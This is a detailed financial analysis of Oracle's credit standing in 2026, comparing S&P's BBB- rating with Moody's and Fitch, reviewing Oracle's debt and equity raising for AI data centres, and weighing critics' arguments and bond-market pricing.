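The stable outlook is more optimistic than the rating alone. S&P could have cut Oracle to BBB- and kept the outlook negative, but its analysts expected "consistent improvements toward profitability" despite the strained leverage and cash flow (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). The outlook therefore reflects S&P's view that the BBB- rating already accounts for the deficits of fiscal 2027 and 2028, and that Oracle would have to do worse than forecast to lose it.

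### How much depends on Oracle's promise

S&P also relied on Oracle's stated commitment to keeping an investment-grade rating. In February 2026, Oracle had told investors that, as well as borrowing, it would raise about $25 billion of equity that year (money from selling shares, which a company never has to repay). Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) linked the announcement to record demand for Oracle's bonds the next day.

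Oracle raised the first $5 billion that month by selling mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into ordinary shares. The remaining $20 billion was still a plan when S&P published its July report. Oracle had sold those shares by the end of August, keeping this part of its promise within weeks of the downgrade.

The equity was decisive in S&P's forecast. If Oracle had borrowed the $25 billion instead, its leverage would have been about 0.6 higher, based on EBITDA of $40 billion. Chang's figure for peak leverage would then have been about 5, far above the limit for BBB-.

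Oracle will probably need more money. S&P forecasts deficits totalling about $67 billion for fiscal 2027 and 2028, and the $20 billion share sale covers less than a third of that. S&P expects Oracle to raise capital over the next two to three years and to sell more shares after 2026 if its rating comes under pressure. Oracle has given S&P reason to trust its intentions, but it isn't obliged to sell shares when S&P wants it to.

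Selling shares also dilutes existing shareholders more when the price falls. At the 4 August price of $129, Oracle would have to issue about 155 million shares to raise $20 billion. At twice that price, roughly where the shares had traded in June, it would need half as many. Bad news about OpenAI or demand for AI would probably hurt both the share price and Oracle's credit, so selling shares to protect the rating would dilute shareholders most just when the rating needed protection.

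New equity can keep leverage below 4.5, but it cannot make free operating cash flow positive, because that measure excludes money raised from investors. Oracle's promise can therefore support the rating through fiscal 2027 and 2028, but by fiscal 2029 the data centres have to earn enough to support it.

### S&P's position since the downgrade

In early August, Chang repeated that he did not expect leverage to exceed 4.5. Later that month, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) projected negative free operating cash flow across Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027. S&P clearly does not consider a few years of negative cash flow enough to rate a hyperscaler junk. Oracle, however, has much less room to borrow than the largest hyperscalers.

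Oracle presented new capital-expenditure plans at an investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October. On 2 November it began selling $10 billion of bonds, partly to pay for them. The prospectus gave an expected S&P rating of BBB-, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026). S&P had therefore not cut Oracle to junk over the new plans by then.

An expected bond rating does not indicate the outlook, however, or show whether S&P still stood by its July forecasts. The projected deficits of $42 billion and $25 billion and the projected leverage peak of 4.4 date from before the investor day. S&P revised its forecasts sharply the last time Oracle raised its spending plans, and even a small revision could use up the leverage margin of 0.1.

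## The favourable view: Oracle, Moody's and Fitch

Moody's and Fitch confirmed their ratings of Oracle on 2 November 2026, five days after Oracle published plans that S&P had not seen when it made its July forecasts. Both ratings stayed one notch above S&P's. The case for the higher grade is that customers have signed contracts for much of the new capacity, and the software business can pay the interest during construction. Oracle's debts also fall due over many years, and it has repeatedly sold shares when it could have borrowed.

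### Oracle's plan of 28 October

At its investor day in Las Vegas, Oracle (2026) set a target of at least $225 billion of revenue in fiscal 2030, which requires growth of more than 35% a year from fiscal 2026. It also aims for an operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating profit, of at least 40% by its own adjusted measure. That margin was about 43% in fiscal 2026, so the plan allows for a slightly lower margin on more than three times the revenue.

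The cash-flow targets matter more to lenders. Hilary Maxson, who joined Oracle as chief financial officer in April, said that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had expected it to still be negative that year, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*. Oracle expects to pay for its growth with its own cash from fiscal 2029 onward.

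Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money from capital markets in fiscal 2027 through 2030, half from shares and half from debt. The limit excludes borrowing to refinance existing debt. It also excludes the $20 billion of shares that Oracle had sold in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes*, 2026). Oracle expects to cover part of its remaining needs with customer prepayments, hardware that customers supply, and vendor financing, which lets Oracle pay equipment suppliers later.

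If Oracle meets these targets, it will pass S&P's test of positive cash flow by fiscal 2029. It could miss its own target for that year by almost $30 billion and still pass.

The target relies on lower spending as well as higher revenue. The Austrian business magazine trend.at's *Oracle beruhigt Anleger mit Cashflow-Prognose* (2026) reported that Maxson attributed the improvement to falling capital expenditure. Oracle expects capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall gradually in fiscal 2029, according to the Hong Kong financial site now財經's *甲骨文料2030年營收達2250億美元 股價飆逾12%*.

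A gradual decline in capital expenditure may not be enough to bring free cash flow to $30 billion. In fiscal 2026 Oracle's operations produced about 41 cents of cash per dollar of revenue, excluding long-dated prepayments. Fitch expects revenue of more than $180 billion in 2029. At the same rate, $180 billion would produce about $73 billion of cash, so reaching $30 billion of free cash flow would leave $43 billion for capital expenditure. Oracle plans to spend about $70 billion on it in fiscal 2027, after prepayments. Its cash margin could improve as new data centres fill up, but customers who have prepaid will also be paying less by then, because Oracle will be providing services they have already paid for.

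### Signed contracts and software income

Oracle has sold much of its new capacity before building it. Its backlog reached $664 billion at the end of August 2026, after it booked more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in three months. According to AlphaSense, the vast majority of those contracts need no extra capital from Oracle because the customers fund the hardware.

The backlog gives good support to forecasts for fiscal 2028 and 2029, the years on which the rating depends. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $90 billion in fiscal 2027 to $180 billion in fiscal 2029, it would total about $307 billion over fiscal 2028 and 2029. Oracle expected to earn about $217 billion, roughly 70% of that total, from contracts it had signed by May 2026. Software, services and hardware brought in $33 billion in fiscal 2026, and much of that income recurs every year, although the backlog may already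 include some of it. Oracle could therefore come close to Fitch's forecast without a new wave of AI contracts if its existing customers pay and its data centres open on time.

Existing contracts cover much less of the fiscal 2030 target. In May 2026 Oracle expected about $217 billion of revenue from its backlog over fiscal 2030 and 2031 combined, but its revenue target for fiscal 2030 alone is $225 billion. Oracle will have to win or renew a great deal of business to reach that target.

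Oracle's older business isn't growing, but it offers lenders some protection if the AI business disappoints. In fiscal 2024, before most of the AI spending, Oracle had free cash flow of $11.8 billion after paying interest and taxes. Its interest expense was about $5.6 billion a year in the August 2026 quarter, and the notes it sold in November, with coupons of 7% to 8.65%, add almost $0.8 billion. A business like Oracle's in fiscal 2024 could pay the interest added since then, though it would struggle to pay rent on unused data centres as well.

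The dates on which Oracle must repay its debt help too. It split the November borrowing into five parts, and only $2 billion of the $10 billion falls due before 2031:

| Year due | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2029 | $2 billion |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion |
| 2037 | $2.5 billion |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion |

Because Oracle's repayments are spread out in this way, one bad year in the bond market need not leave it unable to repay a large share of its debt. But until free cash flow turns positive, Oracle will still have to repay old bonds mostly with new borrowing, probably at higher rates.

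### How Oracle raised $70 billion in 2026

Oracle completed its February fundraising plan by the end of August, and then raised another $20 billion in November.

| Date | What Oracle sold | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Bonds | $25 billion |
| February 2026 | Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $5 billion |
| By the end of August 2026 | Ordinary shares, sold gradually at market prices | $19.9 billion |
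| 2 November 2026 | 86.2 million ordinary shares at $116 each | $10 billion |
| 2 November 2026 | Notes due from 2029 to 2046 | $10 billion |

Half of the $70 billion came from shareholders. This is the best evidence that Oracle means to keep its promise to protect its rating, because selling shares was costly. At $116, the shares were selling for less than half their June price. The number of ordinary shares rose 8%, from 2.88 billion in mid-June to about 3.11 billion after the November sale, and the preferred stock will add more when it converts.

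On 20 November Oracle described the latest sales as its "final capital raise" and said it was "fully funded for this investment cycle", in a statement mainly about its ability to carry out its contract with OpenAI. It also said the vendor financing in its plan was in place, but gave no amount.

The amount matters because Oracle's other resources may not be enough. S&P's July forecasts imply a cash deficit of about $62 billion between September 2026 and May 2028. Fitch counted more than $37 billion of liquidity, meaning cash and credit available at short notice. If that figure excludes the money from the November sales, Oracle had about $57 billion available and would be about $5 billion short. If it includes that money, the gap is about $25 billion. These estimates leave out dividends and assume that Oracle uses all its liquidity, though a treasurer would want to keep some in reserve. Oracle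 will be fully funded only if vendor financing fills the gap or its operations do better than S&P expected in July.

### Using the whole limit in five days

Investors welcomed the October plan, and Oracle's shares closed up 10.7% at $144.54 on 28 October. They fell on each of the next two days. On Monday 2 November, Oracle filed to sell $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes, the full amount it had said it would raise through fiscal 2030. The brokerage Stephens had upgraded the stock 23 minutes before the filing. The shares closed that day at $119.22, 17.5% below their 28 October close, according to Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*.

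Critics of the sale say Oracle abandoned its promise of restraint, because a limit meant to cover nearly four years lasted only three trading days. Investors who bought shares at $144.54 because of the announcement soon saw Oracle sell new ones at $116. Oracle had also said in September that its latest contracts had no incremental impact on its plans to raise capital. That may have been accurate about those contracts, but investors had little warning that Oracle would raise another $20 billion. Oracle has not tied the money to any particular data centre and may use it for anything from equipment to dividends.

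Oracle's defenders can point out that Maxson had called the $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle", which implied that Oracle would raise all of it. She gave a maximum but no timetable. A company that knows it needs money has good reason to raise it early, because a fall in its share price or in the bond market could make the same sum much more expensive to raise later.

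The second reading fits Oracle's words better, and the sale was mostly good news for lenders. It put $10 billion of new equity into the company and reduced the risk of Oracle running short of cash in 2027. Shareholders have a fairer complaint about the timing. But the speed of the sale and the anger about it don't show whether Oracle will keep its promise to raise no more than $20 billion by May 2030. Oracle has used the whole amount, so it has no room for overspending like it reported in fiscal 2026. If costs rise again, it will have to find money that the limit doesn't cover, cut its spending or break the promise. It has also agreed not to sell more shares for 60 days, with some exceptions, but that restriction expires at the start of January 2027.

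### What Moody's and Fitch decided

Fitch kept Oracle at BBB with a stable outlook. It accepted the main promise in Oracle's plan, and Ehsan quotes Fitch as saying that it "does not expect Oracle to raise material incremental capital over the rating horizon". The rating is therefore at risk if Oracle breaks that promise. A large new bond sale in 2027 would add to Oracle's debt and undermine an assumption behind Fitch's forecast.

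Fitch had viewed the contracts favourably a year earlier. Investing.com's *Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025) reported that Fitch linked the spending to multi-year agreements with customers including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Fitch expected the investments to exceed the cash Oracle generated in the near term, but forecast that leverage would approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 and then fall.

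Moody's kept its Baa2 rating and negative outlook. It estimated the total size of Oracle's project at more than $500 billion, over seven times the company's revenue in fiscal 2026. At that scale, a modest error in costs or prices could add tens of billions of dollars to Oracle's debt.

Investing.com's *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* reports that when Moody's adopted the negative outlook in July 2025, it acknowledged that AI infrastructure could bring "dramatic growth and solid profitability". But Moody's expected high leverage and increasingly negative free cash flow while Oracle built that infrastructure. Cash flow has since deteriorated, as Moody's expected. Even a cut to Baa3 would leave Oracle investment grade at Moody's.

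### Leverage compared with the agencies' limits

Fitch said in February 2026 that it might take negative action if Oracle's leverage stayed above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included, according to Ranganathan's Reuters analysis. Oracle's reported debt was about 4.3 times its EBITDA in May 2026, already well over Fitch's limit on that simple measure.

Fitch can still justify a stable outlook because its limit applies to leverage that stays high, not to a temporary rise. Leverage also depends heavily on how an agency defines profit. Oracle's operating income for fiscal 2026 was $20.6 billion under standard accounting rules and $28.9 billion on its adjusted measure, which leaves out costs such as the shares it gives to staff. Adding the whole difference to Oracle's EBITDA of about $30 billion would reduce its leverage from 4.3 to 3.4. The actual reduction would be smaller, because part of the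 difference is amortisation, which EBITDA already excludes. Depending on the adjustments, Oracle's leverage in May was either just below Fitch's limit or far above it.

Leverage should improve if Oracle keeps to its plan. Adding the November notes to the August total puts its debt at roughly $135 billion. If fiscal 2027 revenue reaches $90 billion and EBITDA stays at about 45% of revenue, EBITDA will be about $40 billion. Debt would then be 3.4 times EBITDA by May 2027, even without favourable adjustments. The calculation assumes that debt does not rise further and that Oracle's profit margin holds, although the margin on its cloud and software business has been falling. It also ignores the data-centre leases, which the agencies treat differently.

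Oracle's own target is to have net debt (debt minus cash) below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in fiscal 2029, now財經 reported. That is a surprisingly easy target. If Oracle owed $135 billion and had no cash, it would need EBITDA of only $39 billion, a margin of about 21% on the revenue Fitch expects and less than half the fiscal 2026 level. Oracle may be cautious. It may also expect to owe considerably more by then in forms that its fundraising limit does not cover, such as vendor financing.

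Moody's, which rates Oracle higher than S&P does, warned in February that leverage could approach 5, while S&P expected a peak of 4.4. Moody's calculates leverage by its own method, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Why the ratings differ by a notch

The three agencies have broadly the same facts, and none disputes that Oracle's free cash flow is deeply negative or that its backlog is very large. They differ in how they judge the new business, what they assume about future fundraising, and how long they will wait.

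S&P emphasised that customers might not renew their contracts and that the profits were uncertain, while Fitch has given more weight to customers having signed for several years. Both points are true, but Fitch's reasoning is stronger for revenue up to fiscal 2029, most of which Oracle has already contracted, and S&P's for the 2030s, when Oracle will still be paying rent after many of those contracts have ended.

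S&P also expected Oracle to keep raising capital over the next two to three years, while Fitch now assumes that Oracle has almost finished. Fitch had seen the October plan and the terms of the November sales, which came after S&P's July decision. If Oracle had borrowed the $10 billion it raised from shares, its leverage would be noticeably higher, by about 0.25 on EBITDA of $40 billion. S&P might have reached a milder conclusion in November than it did in July, though it would also have had to consider the new spending plans.

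Moody's and S&P differ less in their views of Oracle than in their current ratings. Both warned in July 2025 that they might downgrade the company, and so far only S&P has done so. A single downgrade by Moody's could close the gap, whereas Fitch's stable outlook is a clearer sign of confidence in Oracle's plan.

### Investors who hold the bonds

David Brown of Neuberger Berman based his confidence on Oracle's commitment to investment-grade ratings. Since he spoke to Reuters in the summer, Oracle has finished one large share sale and carried out another at a low price, which support his view. He doesn't need to be sure that AI data centres will be very profitable, because his argument is about what Oracle's managers will do to protect lenders. But it depends on shareholders continuing to buy new shares if Oracle needs more money.

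Other lenders have also been willing to finance Oracle, though on increasingly expensive terms. Its February bond sale attracted record demand, and in November it sold all $10 billion of its notes, but buyers insisted on much higher interest. Buyers judged the price adequate for the risk, which is a weaker endorsement than agreeing with Fitch's rating.

Buyers of the 2029 and 2046 notes also took on quite different risks. The 2029 notes mature within the period Oracle says it has already funded, so their buyers mainly need the company to avoid a crisis for about three years. The 2046 notes mature after today's AI contracts and most of Oracle's current data-centre leases have expired.

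## The view that Oracle is already a junk credit

S&P and its critics agree that Oracle's credit measures in July 2026 were not those of an investment-grade company. The critics see no good reason to wait until fiscal 2029 for the measures to improve. The fullest versions of this argument come from Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University who also runs a consulting firm, and the newsletter writer Rod Dubitsky.

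The critics place Oracle at very different points on the junk scale. In December 2025 Refinitiv, a financial data business, published an implied rating for Oracle of BB+, the highest junk grade, based on a statistical model. *Oracle Client FAQs* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), a note for CreditSights, found that Oracle's bonds traded like those of companies in the upper part of the BB category. Dubitsky thinks the agencies' ratings are six notches too high and that Oracle belongs in the B or CCC category. He estimates its leverage at 9.3, which depends heavily on how he counts leases.

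B- is six notches below BBB-, and CCC is lower still. S&P uses CCC for borrowers that already depend on favourable conditions to pay what they owe. Oracle doesn't fit that description yet, because it had more than $37 billion of liquidity in November 2026 and had just sold $10 billion of notes. A BB+ rating would be much easier to justify.

Dubitsky also wrote that Jeffrey Gundlach, who founded the bond investment firm DoubleLine, had "said similar", but did not quote him. In remarks that Webull reported in July 2026, Gundlach questioned why Moody's and Fitch had upgraded hundreds of investment vehicles that hold private loans while the weakest publicly traded loans were under stress. He evidently distrusts some ratings, but those remarks are not evidence about Oracle's credit.

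### Koharki's case from S&P's own forecasts

Koharki argues that S&P's forecasts do not support its rating. He compared its figures for 2022 with its forecasts for 2028:

| Measure | Change from 2022 to 2028 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | +239% |
| Debt | +412% |
| Cash flow before investment | +400% to 450% |
| Interest | +271% |
| Free cash flow | -32% |

On these figures, Oracle would have more than three times the revenue and five times the debt, but less free cash flow than at the start. Its free cash flow was about $5 billion in fiscal 2022 and $8.5 billion in fiscal 2023, so a 32% fall would leave $3 billion to $6 billion, depending on which year Koharki started from. That is very little for a company with well over $100 billion of bonds and loans, and a modest overrun in spending would eliminate it.

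This is partly because Oracle will still be buying a lot of equipment in 2028. Koharki's table is somewhat reassuring, because cash flow before investment grows about as fast as debt. However, 2022 may be a flattering year to start from. S&P Global Ratings noted in its June 2022 report that a $4.7 billion litigation payment had just reduced Oracle's cash flow. If Koharki started from fiscal 2022, debt would grow much faster than cash flow once that payment is left out.

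Six weeks after Koharki's article, Oracle set its target of more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. But his criticism is about S&P's forecasts, and S&P did not know of that target when it gave Oracle a stable outlook in July.

### Whether the interest forecast makes sense

Koharki's most specific objection is that interest rises much less than debt. If debt rises 412%, to 5.12 times its starting level, and interest rises to 3.71 times its starting level, the average interest rate would have to fall by about 28% (3.71 / 5.12 ≈ 0.72). Koharki thinks this makes no sense for a company whose finances are getting worse, and he points out that the price of insuring Oracle's debt has risen.

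Oracle's interest expense in fiscal 2022 was $2.76 billion, according to accounts republished by the company-filings site edgar.tools. A 271% rise would take it to $10.2 billion. If interest had risen as fast as debt, it would have reached $14.1 billion, and the difference of $3.9 billion a year needs explaining.

Some of the gap could be interest that Oracle capitalises, meaning it adds the interest to the cost of an asset under construction instead of reporting it as an expense. At an interest rate of 7%, capitalising $3.9 billion would require about $56 billion of unfinished assets throughout the year. Oracle rents most of its data centres and wants to start using its chips quickly, so capitalised interest probably explains only a small part of the gap.

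Timing could explain a little more. Debt is a year-end total, while interest builds up over the year, so money Oracle borrows in May adds to the year's debt but hardly at all to its interest. S&P expected a cash deficit of about $25 billion in fiscal 2028. Even if Oracle borrowed all of that on the last day of the year, the borrowing would be less than a tenth of the debt Koharki's figures imply. The starting year may also be slightly distorted. The Star's *Oracle sells US$15bil of debt, drawing two credit rating cuts* (2021) reported that Oracle borrowed $15 billion in March 2021 to repay debts due through the next year. Its fiscal 2022 interest therefore probably included interest on some debt that it repaid by the end of that year.

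Leases are a much better explanation of Koharki's debt figure. Oracle's borrowings were about $76 billion in May 2022, and a 412% increase would take them to almost $390 billion. If Oracle's cash is deducted from the starting figure, as S&P did in its 2022 leverage limit, the result is still about $275 billion. S&P's cash-flow forecasts suggest borrowings of only roughly $190 billion, which is the May 2026 debt plus the deficits for fiscal 2027 and 2028 and about $12 billion of dividends, minus the planned $20 billion share sale. Koharki's figure must therefore include something else very large, and PPC Land reported that S&P had added Oracle's lease commitments to its debt.

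Most of the cost of those leases never appears as interest, because under American accounting rules a company reports the rent on an ordinary property lease as an operating cost. Oracle's balance sheet for November 2025 listed $16.3 billion of operating lease liabilities separately from its $108.1 billion of borrowings. A lease that has not begun costs nothing yet. Counting leases as debt while leaving rent out of interest makes the average interest rate look lower, even if every bond has become more expensive.

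If the whole $10.2 billion is interest on about $190 billion of bonds and loans, the average rate is 5.4%, compared with 3.6% in fiscal 2022. S&P would then expect Oracle's borrowing costs to rise by half, as Koharki thinks it should. If his 2022 is fiscal 2023, the increase is even larger. This explanation would be weaker if S&P's interest figure included a large charge for leases, but Koharki's calculation, as presented, does not show a mistake in S&P's forecasts.

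Koharki's case is weaker without this argument, but by less than it might seem. Leases explain the puzzle only because Oracle's obligations are growing so fast, and Oracle has to pay rent just as it has to pay interest.

### Doubts about future profits

Koharki also asks why S&P expects so much growth in revenue and profit from a business it believes has little protection from competitors. Signed customer contracts explain the expected revenue growth, because they protect Oracle from cheaper competitors until they expire.

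A signed contract helps secure Oracle's revenue, but the company could still lose money if a data centre opens late or costs more to run than planned. Alex Haissl, who leads software and cloud research at Rothschild & Co Redburn, recommends selling Oracle's shares. He told Ranganathan that the market was still assuming that the data centres would open on time and bring in the expected revenue and profits. Shares can fall a long way without any danger to bondholders, so his recommendation does not amount to a judgement that Oracle is junk.

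Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at the investment firm Brown Advisory, worries about relying on future revenue from customers that do not produce free cash flow. In a June note, the investment firm Algebris considered spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft "aggressive but defensible" because they had begun with so little debt, but it did not consider Oracle's defensible. Bloomberg's *Oracle a ‘Show Me Story’ on Big AI Debt Bet, JPMorgan Says* (2025) had already reported in December 2025 that JPMorgan credit analyst Erica Spear expected the pressure on Oracle's bonds to continue into 2026.

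Some credit analysts looked at the same risks and were more optimistic. Oracle's bonds were trading like junk in January, but Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts*, upgraded them to outperform because they expected growing EBITDA to offset the higher investment. They forecast that leverage including leases would be 3.7 by fiscal 2028. The bonds then fell sharply over the summer, so anyone who bought in April did poorly, but that doesn't settle whether the forecast for 2028 is right.

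### Whether a promise is evidence

Dubitsky wrote on 19 November that S&P had again cited Oracle's "commitment to investment grade" that week as one reason for keeping the rating. He mocked the idea that agencies will keep a company at investment grade just because it promises to stay there. Almost any borrower in Oracle's position would make that promise, so lenders can learn very little from it alone.

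S&P was relying on more than Oracle's promise, since Oracle had already begun raising equity by July. Oracle had also made a similar promise when it bought Cerner in 2022, saying it expected to keep an investment-grade rating. S&P estimated leverage of 5 including the purchase, or 4 without the litigation payment, and warned that Oracle would have to reduce its debt and buy back fewer shares. By July 2025 leverage had fallen to 3.3, and Oracle had kept its BBB rating.

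In the same 2022 report, S&P thought Oracle had a strong incentive to keep its word, because it would find it "extremely difficult to manage such a large debt structure in the high-yield market". The incentive is stronger now that the debt is larger. But S&P also predicted that after any period of debt reduction, Oracle "will probably find new opportunities to leverage its balance sheet". Oracle did that with AI data centres, and its next attempt to reduce debt might also end in more borrowing.

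Other companies have made the promise with mixed results:

- Boeing had a BBB- rating from S&P in 2024, when strikes and production problems were draining its cash. It said it was committed to investment grade, and in October it raised about $24 billion by selling ordinary shares and mandatory convertible preferred stock. It kept the rating.
- Ford had made an investment-grade rating one of its financial aims. Moody's cut it to junk in September 2019 after its profits and cash flow weakened, and S&P did the same in March 2020, when the pandemic had closed its factories.
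- Kraft Heinz committed itself to investment grade when Kraft and Heinz merged in 2015. In February 2020 it chose to keep its dividend despite weak earnings, and Fitch and S&P cut it to junk.

Boeing's actions most closely match Oracle's, including the kinds of shares it sold. A company can keep this promise if selling new equity is enough to solve the problem and its managers are willing to do so. Kraft Heinz was unwilling to make a sacrifice that might have saved its rating. Ford's main problem was its business, which its managers could not fix quickly enough.

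Oracle's managers have shown that they are willing to sell shares at a low price, but they haven't given up the dividend. In September Oracle declared a quarterly payment of $0.50 a share, or about $6 billion a year on the current number of shares. Suspending it would save more than Oracle pays in interest each year at the August rate. Oracle could therefore also protect its rating by suspending the dividend, and continuing to pay it during a cash shortage would be a good reason to doubt the promise. But the promise is little help with S&P's cash-flow test for fiscal 2029, which depends mostly on customers paying.

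### Whether agencies are slow to downgrade

Dubitsky expects Oracle's rating to become one of the agencies' worst failures since the 2008 financial crisis. A columnist for The Information recalled that before the crisis, Moody's and S&P had described securities full of risky mortgages as among the safest investments. The columnist was more hopeful about the agencies' recent work, including S&P's detailed analysis of a $27 billion data centre project for Meta.

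Critics often blame such failures on the issuer-pays model, in which the company that sells a bond pays for its rating. The agency earns more when a company borrows often, and the company can take some of its business elsewhere if it dislikes the rating. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging issuers, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

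Moody's began charging companies in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until 1974, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared bonds that both agencies had rated. When only Moody's charged companies, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P did too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or that had weaker credit quality.

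Oracle sold $35 billion of bonds in 2026 and has weak credit for its grade, so the study's findings would lead us to expect a somewhat generous rating. But the evidence is from the 1970s, before many of today's rules and safeguards, and concerns averages across many bonds, so it can't show that Oracle's rating is inflated, let alone by six notches. S&P downgraded Oracle even though it charges the company for its ratings.

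Slow rating changes can have a more innocent cause, which is that agencies try to rate companies "through the cycle", changing a rating only when they believe the borrower's condition has changed permanently. Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken studied this policy in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004) and found that agencies tended to wait until a rating was more than a full notch away from the level a statistical model predicted, and then closed only part of the gap.

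Oracle's recent history fits that pattern. In December 2025, Refinitiv's implied rating of BB+ was two notches below S&P's BBB, and S&P cut Oracle to BBB- seven months later. (Refinitiv called the gap six notches because it wrongly gave S&P's rating as A+.) Refinitiv also found that when the gap is large, agencies move towards the implied rating four to five times as often as they move away from it. That record suggests another cut is more likely than an upgrade, but the remaining gap is only one notch and Refinitiv has an interest in promoting its model. Spinel Capital's *What the Bond Market Knows* also notes that S&P kept its BBB rating while the cost of insuring Oracle's debt was rising.

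The agencies say their slowness helps investors, because a rating that followed every market swing would force funds that can hold only investment-grade debt to sell in a panic and buy back at higher prices after the recovery. S&P took a similar view of AI's threat to ordinary software companies. Bloomberg's *AI Won’t Trigger Wave of Downgrades in Software Sector, S&P Says* (2026) reported that S&P expected the effects on credit to be gradual and to vary by company, unlike the sudden shock of the pandemic. This defence works best when a problem is likely to pass. If Oracle's contracts turn out to be unprofitable, waiting will only have delayed the warning to lenders.

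The agencies have not always been slow to downgrade Oracle. Fitch and Moody's downgraded it when it sold the $15 billion of bonds in March 2021, and Fitch called the sale a "deviation" from its expectation that Oracle would pay off debts as they fell due. Those cuts left Oracle safely within investment grade. A cut to junk would do far more harm to Oracle and its lenders, so an agency might reasonably want stronger evidence before making one. Critics can fairly answer that a rating should measure the risk of default, regardless of the harm it might cause.

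### Dubitsky's shortfall scenarios

Dubitsky estimated that Oracle's AI expansion would fall about $172 billion short of the money it needed if customers paid 75% of what they had promised. If they paid 25%, the shortfall would be about $514 billion.

Other sources support several of the figures behind his wider argument. He counted about $300 billion of binding lease and purchase commitments. EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) puts lease commitments at $288 billion at the end of August, and adding the $13 billion of purchase commitments that S&P counted in May gives about $301 billion. His estimate that OpenAI accounts for 45% of the backlog is slightly lower than S&P's.

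In Dubitsky's two scenarios, cutting the share of promised payments that Oracle receives from 75% to 25% adds $342 billion to the shortfall, or $6.84 billion per percentage point. Total promised payments must therefore be about $684 billion, close to Oracle's August backlog of $664 billion. If every customer paid in full, the same calculation would leave a shortfall of about $1 billion, so Oracle would roughly break even.

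That break-even starting point matters more than either scenario. Oracle expects an operating margin of at least 40% in fiscal 2030, and a margin near that would leave a large profit on the contracts to absorb unpaid bills. Break-even could mean that the contracts are very poor, but it would also result from counting 15 to 19 years of rent against contracts that mostly last about five years. That calculation would assume that the data centres earn nothing once those contracts expire, which is extreme even though they might earn less by then.

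Drawing a straight line between the scenarios also means assuming that Oracle's costs stay the same however little its customers pay, and that it earns nothing from the capacity they give up. In December 2025 Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's chief executives, said that unused capacity "very quickly gets allocated" to other customers, according to *Oracle shares slide on $15B increase in data center spending*. The table shows how much the result would change if Oracle recovered half of the lost revenue by reselling capacity.

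| Share of promised payments received | Shortfall with no resale | Shortfall if Oracle recovers half the lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about $1 billion | about $1 billion |
| 75% | $172 billion | about $87 billion |
| 50% | about $343 billion | about $172 billion |
| 25% | $514 billion | about $258 billion |

Recovering half might be optimistic. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Oracle would be competing for new customers with every other owner of spare chips. Magouyrk spoke when computing power was scarce.

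Oracle might avoid some of the costs instead. Dubitsky reports that only one of its five main campuses is running, with about 8% of the planned capacity. He presents this as a danger, because Oracle must pay the rent whatever happens. But it also means Oracle has yet to buy many of the chips for those sites, and it could cancel or delay some purchases if a customer got into trouble early. A default in 2029, after Oracle had filled the buildings with equipment, would cost it much more.

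The scenarios also differ greatly in likelihood. On Dubitsky's estimate of OpenAI's share, trouble at OpenAI alone could reduce total customer payments to 75% of what was promised, if it paid about 44% of what it owes and everyone else paid in full. For the total to fall to 25%, OpenAI would have to pay nothing and Oracle's other customers less than half of what they had promised.

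## What bond and default-swap prices say

Investors who trade Oracle's debt face the same uncertainties as the rating agencies but can reassess them every day. The price of a five-year credit default swap, which insures a lender against default by Oracle, rose to a record 384.87 basis points on 4 December 2026, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. The price had nearly doubled since S&P's downgrade in July, although no agency had cut Oracle's rating again.

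### Yields and spreads since September 2025

A bond's yield is the government bond yield plus a credit spread, and only the spread reflects investors' view of the borrower. Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) shows that the company sold a five-year note on 24 September 2025 at a yield of 4.464%, made up of a government bond yield of 3.714% and a spread of 75 basis points.

The table follows Oracle's borrowing costs from that sale. Most news reports gave either a yield or a spread, so it has gaps.

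| Date | Oracle bond | Yield | Spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | New five-year note | 4.46% | 75 |
| 24 September 2025 | New 40-year note | – | 137 |
| 2 February 2026 | New 20-year note | – | 170 |
| 11 June 2026 | Note due 2041 | – | 200 |
| 11 June 2026 | Bond due 2052 | – | 209 |
| Mid-July 2026 | Ten-year bonds | about 6.5% | – |
| 20 July 2026 | Bond due 2036 | – | 205 |
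| 20 July 2026 | Bond due 2056 | – | 263 |
| Early August 2026 | Range across its bonds | 7% to 8% | – |
| 2 November 2026 | New note due 2031 | 7.45% | – |
| 2 November 2026 | New note due 2046 | 8.65% | about 360 (first suggestion) |
| 4 December 2026 | Bonds due 2031 | 8.47% | – |

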